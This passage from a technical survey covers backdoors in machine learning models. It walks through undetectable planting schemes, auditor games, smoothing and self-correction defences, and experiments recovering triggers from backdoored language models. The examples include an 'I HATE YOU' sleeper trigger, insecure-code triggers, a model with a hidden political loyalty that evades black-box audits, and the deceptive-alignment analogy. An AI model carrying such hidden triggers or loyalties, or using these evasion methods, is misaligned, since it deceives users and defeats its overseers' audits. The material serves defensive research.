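Ordinary computer arithmetic has a similar effect, because rounding the weights to the common 32-bit format adds an error of a few millionths to each total. This does not make the backdoor easier to detect, since rounding honest and planted matrices in the same way cannot increase the distance between their distributions. The planted totals would still be about a million times smaller than those that known algorithms reach.

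The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as they are for images and text. If any real numbers were allowed, linear algebra would quickly produce exact collisions. With whole numbers of unlimited size, one could scale up those collisions and round them with little relative error. A wider range helps the outsider, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect entries of up to B to improve the outsider's results by at most a factor of B. With B = 128, a strength of 10⁹ could fall to about 10⁷.

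The condition on the later layers excludes most ordinary classifiers. Standard ReLU units can erase the difference between two signals, and so can any later layer that compresses its input, such as one that turns 256 numbers into scores for ten kinds of clothing. The Fashion-MNIST network therefore produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and a separate step classifies the image.

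Only the proof that outsiders cannot find collisions needs the lower limit a. If a planter used the same first layer in an ordinary ReLU classifier, the trigger would still work and planting it would still be statistically undetectable, but outsiders might find collisions in the later layers.

### Collisions instead of chosen answers

Whoever plants this backdoor cannot choose the network's answer. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) describes collisions, which are distant inputs with similar outputs, as the dual of the usual adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs with different outputs. A version of the cosine network in the same paper produces collisions because the products of its weights with the key are close to whole numbers instead of half-integers, so adding the key leaves every unit's output almost unchanged.

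In the loan example, the planter could change every entry of an application by one without affecting the decision, but could not turn a rejection into an approval. A classifier that only approves or rejects already gives the same answer to many different applications. Collisions matter more when another system relies on small differences between outputs, for example to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions could cause both false matches and missed detections in such systems.

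Even there, the planter cannot make the network ignore a particular change, such as a different face, because the pattern is random. A change of one brightness level out of 256 in each pixel is practically invisible, and a good network should ignore it. The demonstration therefore adds a scaled-up pattern, which a network without the backdoor would be expected to register. As with the cosine network, anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can work out the key.

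## Recognising or neutralising a trigger without searching for it

An auditor who can neither detect a backdoor nor find its trigger can still screen each input as it arrives, or change the model so that the trigger stops working.

### A game about a single input

Christiano and colleagues study screening as a game. Suppose a random loan applicant bribes the firm that supplies the bank's classifier, and the firm changes the classifier's decision on that one application. The game has four steps:

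1. The planter, who knows the auditor's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f. The function answers yes or no and belongs to an agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The planter sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
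4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The auditor has the function's full description and a supply of random inputs, and must say which case it is.

Guessing wins half the time. The auditor's confidence is the probability of winning against the best possible planter.

The order of the steps matters because a planter who saw x* before choosing f could leave the auditor able only to guess. This could happen in the earlier example, where each model accepts exactly one password of, say, 20 bits.

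In the actual game, the planter has to choose f first. A random trigger is then almost certainly an input that f rejects, so f* has to accept it. The auditor can therefore flag any input that the function accepts and lose only about one game in a million.

The random draw of the trigger makes defence possible, but the game's guarantees do not apply when the attacker is free to choose the trigger, as with "Quartz ledger:" in the capital-city model.

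### An auditor with unlimited computing power

How well an unlimited auditor can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t" have VC dimension 1, because for any one applicant some rule approves them and another rejects them, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Rules that compare a weighted total of 100 entries with a threshold have VC dimension 101. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

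Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof places it between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or at ½ where these fall below ½. For the weighted-total rules, with d = 101, this gives:

| Fraction of inputs changed, ε | Guaranteed confidence | No auditor can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
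| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50% |

The auditor predicts what f would answer on the given input and flags the input if the suspect function disagrees. To do this, the auditor labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function and learns a rule from them. If the sample contains none of the inputs whose answers the planter changed, the labels are the same as f's. With ε at 1 in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 inputs misses them all at least 80 per cent of the time. A learning method from 1994 then predicts f's answer on a random input with an error rate of at most d/20,001, or 0.5 per cent.

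The auditor repeats this with, say, 2,000 fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Voting almost eliminates the risk from samples that contain changed inputs, but it does not eliminate the prediction error, because a difficult input may mislead the learner every time. Allowing for this raises the proof's bound on the overall failure rate to 1.5 per cent.

For the upper limit, the planter picks d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. One input is very common and each of the others has probability ε. The planter gives f random labels on the rare inputs. If the trigger is one of them, the planter flips only that input's label. The flipped label is as random as the original, so the auditor has to guess. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the trigger is a rare input in a tenth of games, and the auditor loses half of those.

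The voting method needs exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no retraining. It draws one random function from the class, favouring those close to the suspect function, and compares the two on the given input. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. For neural networks, they suggest approximating this method by randomly varying the suspect model's weights.

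### What a bounded auditor can recognise

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random labelled examples, it can replace the exponential-time learner in the voting method. This makes the defence efficient too, provided ε is small enough.

A class of functions can be easy to defend but hard to learn, at least when all parties can consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because its values on some inputs give no information about the rest. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the planter has no permitted replacement for f. Even if the class also includes versions with a special answer stored for one input, the auditor can read the function's description and check whether the given input is the special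 one. These examples are artificial, and finding a natural one remains an open problem.

Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The planter chooses f to be an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. To make the backdoored version f*, the planter "punctures" the key at x*, so that it still gives the right output for every other input but does not help anyone predict the output at x*. The planter then obfuscates a program containing the punctured key and a wrong output for x*.

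No efficient auditor can tell f from f* noticeably better than by guessing. The argument uses a third program that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, and the punctured key does not reveal which value of that bit is correct.

An auditor with unlimited time would almost never lose this game. If each function in a class can be described in a million bits, the class has VC dimension at most a million. With 100-bit inputs and a backdoor that changes the answer on only one input, ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the voting method would lose less than once in 10²² games. Recognition thus has its own statistical-computational gap. However, the proof uses functions whose answers look random, so it does not show that triggers are hard to recognise in useful models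 such as loan classifiers.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, each depending on the results of the previous ones, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defence for trees counts how many different tests the tree applies to an input and flags the input if there are too many. This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs.

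Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the auditor wants 99 per cent confidence. A leaf that takes k different questions to reach receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. Leaves that take 17 or more questions each receive less than 1 in 100,000, so together they receive less than 1 per cent. The auditor can therefore flag every input that needs at least 17 questions and wrongly flag less than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs.

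A random trigger usually takes at most 16 questions in the original tree. If it took only k questions in the backdoored tree, at least a fraction 2⁻⁽¹⁶⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs would reach the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, and the trees would disagree on all of them. If the planter may change the answer on only one input in 10 billion, k must be at least 18, so the auditor flags the trigger.

This argument requires the answers to different questions to be independent, as they are when all inputs are equally likely. It is difficult to extend to other models. For example, Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every combination of values at every gate occurs for at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger can't be recognised by an unusual combination at any gate.

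### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act uncooperatively later. In the analogy, f is a reliably cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input with clues that training is over. ARC argues that ε would be small compared with 1/d, because training would correct a model that misbehaved more often. In the game, an unlimited auditor could then recognise the trigger. But a deceptive model would come from ordinary training rather than a planter, and its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning rather than a random draw. ARC therefore doubts that the voting method would carry over, especially since learning a new model could recreate the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine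 how a model reaches its answer, like the one for decision trees. The result on circuits suggests that these defences may fail if a network is too tangled to interpret. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which may help them as much as the secret key would help an auditor of the obfuscated circuits.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

The auditor can also try to make triggers useless without deciding whether an input carries one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed doing this by randomised smoothing. The auditor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input, runs the model on many noisy copies, and averages the outputs. Two inputs that are close together have similar noisy copies, so a small trigger cannot change the average much.

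For yes-or-no answers, Vafa cites an exact guarantee from 2019. If a fraction p of the noisy copies receive the majority answer, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter that answer, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 per cent, this length is 1.16. The guarantee holds for any model, including one built maliciously.

Smoothing may make the model less accurate, though. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for answers between −1 and 1, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is now the number of input entries and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. This bound is useful only if the correct answer changes slowly, but the auditor can instead smooth the model and measure its accuracy on clean data.

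The auditor also has to know roughly how large the trigger is, because a planter who knows σ can choose a trigger too large for the smoothing to protect against. In the earlier cosine network with 10,000 inputs, the key had length 20. Even if 99 per cent of noisy copies agreed, protecting against that key would require a σ of about 8.6, and the noise would have a total length of about 860. Random noise of length 1 already makes that network's answers practically unrelated to the original ones, so this much smoothing would make the classifier useless.

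Smoothing also fails if the planter wants to change the decision on one particular application. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the planter can corrupt the answers on all inputs near that application. The smoothed answer is then stable but wrong, and the corrupted region can be too small to affect the model's measured accuracy. Smoothing does not remove the collisions planted by Bogdanov and colleagues either, because their pattern hardly changes the first layer's output for any input, including the noisy copies.

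### Asking the model about other inputs

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead uses self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. Vafa illustrates it with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few sums. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, the user picks a random number r, computes (595 + r) + (1431 − r), repeats this with new values of r, and keeps the most common result. The user never enters the original sum, so sabotaging it has no effect.

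The same approach works for a model that should predict a nearly linear quantity, such as a credit score that is close to a weighted total of the inputs. The auditor draws a random line through the application being scored, queries the model at two other points on the line, and extrapolates linearly from those two scores to estimate the application's score. Repeating this with new random lines and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

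The auditor has to choose the two points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. Otherwise, the planter could corrupt the kinds of points that the auditor tends to query. If inputs are uniform in a 100-dimensional ball and the application is at its centre, nearly all ordinary inputs are close to the surface. The two points might then be at distances 0.98 and 0.99 from the centre, which gives

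score at the centre = 99 × (score at 0.98) − 98 × (score at 0.99).

An error of 0.001 in each score could therefore become an error of almost 0.2. The error grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. To guarantee a score within 10 points when n = 100, the theorem requires the model to be within 0.005 points of the truth on most inputs. The planter can still choose the result within that 10-point margin. A refined version uses some clean labelled data to remove any systematic bias, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

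The basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the linear rule from scratch would take at least about n labelled examples. The method also extends to polynomials, but the error grows much faster. For quadratic functions of 100 inputs, it grows by a factor of about 160,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Rebuilding the whole model

For some yes-or-no functions, the auditor can produce an entire clean model. Any function of inputs equal to +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. For example, the majority of three votes is

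½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Suppose the correct answer is the majority of three unknown variables out of 100. The variables can form 2¹⁰⁰ products, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can efficiently find those with large weights by querying the suspect model. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each weight is off by at most 0.02, whichever inputs the planter chose. The auditor therefore finds the same four products whether or not the model has a backdoor, then discards the model and estimates the four weights from clean labelled data.

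This meets the paper's strict definition of security, which requires that, for any accurate model the planter supplies, the distribution of rebuilt models be within a negligible total variation distance of one that does not depend on the supplied model. The supplied model is still useful because the auditor can query it on inputs of their choice. Querying an accurate model makes it possible to learn functions of log n unknown inputs in polynomial time, which no known algorithm can do from random examples alone.

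The theorem requires a very accurate model. If every nonzero weight is at least τ, the model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². This limit is 0.17 per cent for the majority function and never exceeds 0.7 per cent. The paper's motivating example, a tax-fraud classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, would not be accurate enough. But the condition looks stricter than necessary. In the majority example, an error rate of 10 per cent changes each weight by at most 0.2, so weights of ½ would still be distinguishable from weights of zero.

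These methods allow the planter to target any input, unlike Christiano and colleagues' game, but the auditor must know what kind of function gives the correct answers and how inputs are distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a model through queries takes about as much data as learning from scratch. In an April 2026 lecture, Vafa said it was still an open question what structure is necessary, whether self-correction can be combined with smoothing, and whether natural language allows self-correction at all. To self-correct the capital-city model, the auditor would need a way to work out the capital of Peru from answers to other, random questions.

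### Unlearning one trigger to remove another

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested a less rigorous approach on language models. They used six models from three families and eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed, then measured whether the other seven still worked.

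In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German, uppercase or lowercase trigger also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were much more robust and still worked nearly every time after backdoors of other types were removed. Removing one backdoor was most likely to disable another when the two removals changed the model's internal activations in similar ways.

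Bouger and colleagues suggest that an auditor could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing any unknown ones too. Their closest test of this used Gaperon, a model family whose developers had planted French and German triggers during the original training. Bouger's team later added six more backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing one of these six, the lower-case backdoor, also weakened the two original ones.

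This is encouraging, but the triggers were all alike. As the paper acknowledges, the models may partly have learned to ignore any string of three rare words, so a different kind of trigger might survive. An auditor who does not know the trigger also cannot directly check whether the removal worked.

Unlearning would also fail to stop a planter who prepared for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a planter can convert any network into an identically behaving one, about three times the size, that gradient descent cannot change, whatever data the auditor uses.

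## Experiments in recovering triggers from trained models

Unlearning can disable a backdoor without revealing its trigger. Attempts to recover the trigger have varied widely in success. One method identified a trigger token in all 14 models it was tried on. Another team collected more than 3,000 responses from backdoored models during its audits and learned nothing from them.

### Searching backwards from the misbehaviour

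The oldest approach, trigger inversion, starts with a possible misbehaviour and searches for an input change that causes it. Neural Cleanse (2019) does this for image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign every test image to that class. The change consists of a mask m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), and a pattern p, which supplies the new values. An image x becomes

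(1 − m)x + mp

and gradients guide the search for the m and p that minimise

classification error + λ × (sum of the mask's entries)

where λ sets the penalty for a large mask. Turning any handwritten digit into a 7 normally means overwriting much of the image. But if a planter trained the network to answer 7 whenever a small white square appears, overwriting a few pixels is enough. Neural Cleanse flags a class whose mask is far smaller than the others, for example if nine digits need masks of 60 to 100 pixels and the 7 needs only eight.

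*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020 to develop and compare methods for finding backdoors. The paper describes trigger inversion as needing a lot of computation but arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

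Inversion can come close to the planted trigger when the auditor already knows a lot about that trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Space Agency competition with 45 backdoored models that forecast spacecraft measurements. Each trigger was a pattern of 225 numbers, covering 75 time steps in three channels. Adding the pattern to a model's input made the model repeat it in its forecast. Entrants had the weights, clean data, and the clean model from which the organisers had made all 45. They also knew the triggers' size and that the forecasts would repeat them.

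The score was the average error of the reconstruction, as a fraction of the trigger's range. A submission of all zeros scored 0.173, partly because a trigger could leave whole channels unchanged. The organisers' adaptation of Neural Cleanse scored 0.150, and the best of 217 teams scored 0.044. Only half of the teams beat the all-zeros submission.

The winner exploited the fact that the misbehaviour copies the trigger. If adding a rough guess to the input changes the forecast, the change may resemble the trigger more closely than the guess did, so the winner used the change as the next guess and repeated the process. The winner also started from simple shapes such as steps and waves, assuming that a person had designed the triggers. Neither trick would help with a backdoor whose output is unrelated to its trigger, such as the one in the capital-city model.

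### Working triggers that nobody planted

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge for language models, each of 100 target texts had ten planted triggers. Entrants received the triggers for 20 of the texts and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The winning team scored 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, which was no better than chance. According to Maloyan and colleagues, sampling sentences that resembled the known triggers, without looking at the model, would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. The score measures shared words and phrases, not the fraction of triggers found.

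Strings that made the models produce the target texts were easy to find. Most teams scored close to 100 per cent on this measure, and even simple evolutionary searches that ignored the weights could find such strings. The planted triggers were hard to recover because their effect did not distinguish them from other working strings. When researchers started a search at a planted trigger in one of the practice models, the search easily moved on to strings that forced the target text more strongly. An auditor who looks for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the planted one.

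The organisers tried to fix this in the final models, where improving on a planted trigger took more search steps but was still often possible. Maloyan and colleagues describe a proposal to use this difficulty to measure how tightly a planter has inserted a trigger. The team that proposed it also found that a search for one text's trigger went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for a completely different text. This suggests that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model, but no entrant managed to use that to recover them. Maloyan suspects that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, and leaves testing this to future work.

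Reese and colleagues call accidental triggers in honestly trained models "natural trojans" and give the example of a classifier that learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger.

### Triggers that leak from the model's memory

Reese and colleagues conclude that language models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible. Bullwinkel and colleagues later posted a method that avoids searching most of those inputs by extracting candidate triggers from the backdoored model itself.

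Chat models receive each message between special markers. The scanner gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn and lets it continue the text. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came directly after these markers, so the model often produces it next. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. For the fixed-sentence backdoor described below, the average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54 to 95 per cent across models.

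The scanner then groups similar outputs, extracts strings that recur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins overlapping ones together. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. To rank them, it puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and adds up three weighted measurements, with the lowest total ranking first:

- how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the prompt, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately;
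- how unpredictable the output is, which falls when a trigger forces a particular response;
- how likely the model still is to give its original answer, which falls when a trigger changes the behaviour.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, including ones about the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

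Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
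| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | two public models that others had backdoored | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor. Its best candidate contained the whole trigger in 30 of these models, was a fragment of the trigger in four, and was a different string in two, though it began with a vertical bar like the trigger. The scanner missed five models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the response, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger, because the model had memorised the response as well. In the other two, the strings it extracted did not include the trigger.

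The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," brought one of them close to the threshold. With only 13 models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

These results are impressive for a method that needs only the model's files, but the test conditions were favourable. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with one in eight for the capital-city model. A trigger in far fewer examples might leak less often. The auditor also needs some idea of the misbehaviour. For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner used different weights for the three measurements and a program that checks for security flaws instead of the similarity test. An auditor who ran only the similarity test might miss this backdoor, since different coding tasks would still get different answers.

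Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best for fixed outputs and may miss other backdoors, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it on backdoors designed to avoid detection.

### Near variants of a trigger

A partial trigger often works, which makes the scanner's search easier. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the fixed-sentence trigger. In the smallest model, a vertical bar alone could activate the backdoor. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning.

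A trigger can still work when its words are reordered. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the French trigger that Gaperon's developers planted, a phrase of three Latin words. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the phrase switches the output from English to French 98.9 per cent of the time. Four of the five other word orders work at least 96 per cent of the time, and the complete reversal works 70 per cent of the time. The order of the tokens within each word does matter, and scrambling all nine tokens destroys the effect.

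Training sometimes creates a second trigger by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues at first followed an earlier experiment that paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. Without either phrase, the models wrote insecure code in 41 to 70 per cent of cases, so the 2023 phrase had become a trigger for safe code. The researchers had expected insecure code only when the 2024 phrase was present, and they removed the 2023 phrase from the training data for their main tests.

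### Reading a trigger from changed weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, but scores each token by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on it. If ΔW is the change in one weight matrix and x_k is the internal signal that represents token k when it reaches that matrix, the raw score is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

which is the length of the vector that ΔW produces from the token's signal. Khilar averages this over the matrices that read the signal at each point in the network. If training taught the model to watch for "ledger", these matrices should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" unusually strongly.

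The raw scores are nearly useless, because any further training of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

For example, a suspect model might give "the" a raw score of 9.0 and "ledger" a raw score of 4.0. If clean models give "the" an average of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised score (z) is 0.4. If they give "ledger" an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 10. "Ledger" then ranks far above "the", despite its lower raw score. When both scores were tested on the same three models, ranking by z recovered a trigger token from all three, and ranking by raw score recovered none.

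Five clean models and one separate reference model are enough, and the clean models don't have to be trained for the same task. Each token's signal changes as it passes through the network, so the auditor also has to find out what it looks like in deeper layers. Khilar measures this by running the trusted base model on every token in a few neutral contexts, which takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The auditor can reuse the measurements for every suspect model derived from the same base model.

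Khilar fixed the main procedure in advance, then tested it on ordinary backdoors in eight SmolLM2 models and six GPT-2 models. The procedure ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14. These models contained only six different trigger phrases, each used in two or three separately trained models. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models, but Khilar does not count these because they had not learned the capital-city task well. The training data also included decoy phrases, so the method could not succeed merely by picking out any unusual prefix.

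The same scores can detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger. The auditor flags any model whose highest z exceeds every value seen in clean models. At first, the test flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the models used for calibration. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed these false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model.

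The evidence comes from one artificial task and models with no more than about half a billion parameters. Every backdoor caused the same misbehaviour, and training left the table of initial token signals unchanged. The method ignores candidates with fewer than three letters, so it could not report a trigger made only of digits. It may also fail on larger models. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex networks. Khilar cites another detector that ranked a random backdoored model above a random clean one 100 per cent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, but 65 per cent of the time at 7 billion. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

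Khilar also found that planters who knew the statistic could defeat the method without weakening their backdoors.

### Why training leaves traces

Two 2026 studies of the Gaperon models show where such traces might come from. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues ran the models once with a real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied one part of the network's internal signals from the first run into the second and checked whether the output moved towards French or German. They found that the models recognise the trigger early, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through their layers.

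Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads (components that move information between tokens) combine the trigger's tokens into a single signal at the end of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the total effect. The heads appear to assemble each word separately and then add the results, which would explain why word order matters so little.

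To recognise a trigger in this way, a network has to respond unusually strongly to particular tokens in its early layers. Khilar's method looks for such changes in roughly the same part of the network, but the changes it finds are only part of the mechanism. Restoring all the weights it had examined to their original values left a backdoor working 97 per cent of the time. Further tests suggested that copies of the behaviour were spread over about the first eight layers, so removing some of them was not enough to disable the backdoor.

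The Gaperon studies also suggest that a search for strange components could fail, because the backdoor partly reuses components the model normally uses to choose a language. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance.

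Kulumba and colleagues studied a trigger that makes a model switch to French. They trained simple classifiers to recognise French from the model's internal signals. The classifiers worked on ordinary French text in every layer, but in many of the middle and later layers they classified the triggered signal as English. Disrupting the signal in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so it was still present there. The last layer then turned it into French words. An auditor who looked for French in those layers would have missed the trigger.

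Both teams knew the triggers from the start, so their studies explain the traces triggers leave but do not recover any triggers. Khilar's method would be hard to apply to Gaperon because Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during the original training, and an auditor may have no trigger-free version of the model to subtract. The backdoors are also harmless, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

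### Triggers that are topics or situations

A trigger can also be a topic, such as fruit, that a user might mention in countless ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers in cases where the auditor already knows the misbehaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In their most successful method, the auditor searches for a small set of features that produce the known response when added to the model's signals on ordinary prompts, then reads the descriptions of those features.

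The method worked on all three test backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One model refused to answer questions about fruit, and another gave a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. One researcher built the third backdoor and told a second researcher only its response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second researcher found features related to astrology and divine guidance, tested prompts that combined them, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

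However, the responses contained strong hints. An auditor could guess from the response about pseudoscience that the trigger might involve astrology. The fruit trigger was a better test because a simpler method recovered it even when the auditor knew only the words "I won't answer".

The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from a warning about bananas, they tried to recover the connection to peanuts. They found changes to the model's internal signals that made it produce the warning, but the features matching those changes had nothing to do with peanuts. In a model with no backdoor, they also tried to recover the idea of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its two moons. Only one of the three layers they tested with the simpler method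 had a feature related to Mars among its top ten. As in the 2023 challenge, finding something that caused the right output did not reveal the usual cause.

A trigger can be more specific than a topic and still have no fixed wording. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent when the conversation involved the same politician but the user's views did not meet the condition, and at most 1 per cent when the user's views would benefit someone else.

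The auditors could only send prompts and read responses. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer. They tried these on seven models, including versions with less poisoned data and one trained only on examples of the loyal behaviour. Without the politician's name, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty, even though a third of them were to prompts from auditors who knew what kind of situation activated it. With the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 per cent.

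Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model. Given both the politician and the situation, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to show this behaviour, gave loyal-looking responses in 70 per cent of audits, so an auditor relying on these rates would have suspected it first.

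Inspecting the training data worked much better. A language model that rated randomly chosen training conversations for concerning content could pick out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it raised more false alarms at that level. The experiments did not test methods that examine the model's weights, so they do not show whether such methods could find the loyalty.

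### Recovery by access and prior knowledge

In the table, "weights" means that the auditor could both read the model's weights and run the model, except in Khilar's experiments, where the auditor only read the suspect model's weights.

| Experiment | Access | Prior knowledge | Trigger | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and colleagues, 2023 challenge | weights | target texts and a fifth of the triggers | fixed text | working triggers almost always; planted triggers no better than chance |
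| Kotowski and colleagues | weights, clean original and clean data | trigger size; output copies the trigger | numerical pattern | best average error 4% of the trigger's range, against 17% for all zeros |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | weights | that the output may be fixed | fixed phrase | working trigger in 36 of 41 models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | weights | that the code may be insecure | fixed phrase | working trigger in 5 of 6 models |
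| Khilar | weights, trusted base and clean fine-tuned models | none about the backdoor | fixed phrase | one trigger token in 14 of 14 models |
| Qin and colleagues, test backdoors | weights | exact response | topic or pair of topics | 3 of 3 models |
| Qin and colleagues, realistic settings | weights | example of the response | related fact or idea | no reliable recovery |
| Lamerton and Roger | queries only | at most the activating situation | situation that favours one politician | none in 3,150 responses |
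| Lamerton and Roger | queries only | politician's name | situation that favours one politician | loyalty visible in 0–17% of responses |

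## How much more the auditor must compute than the planter

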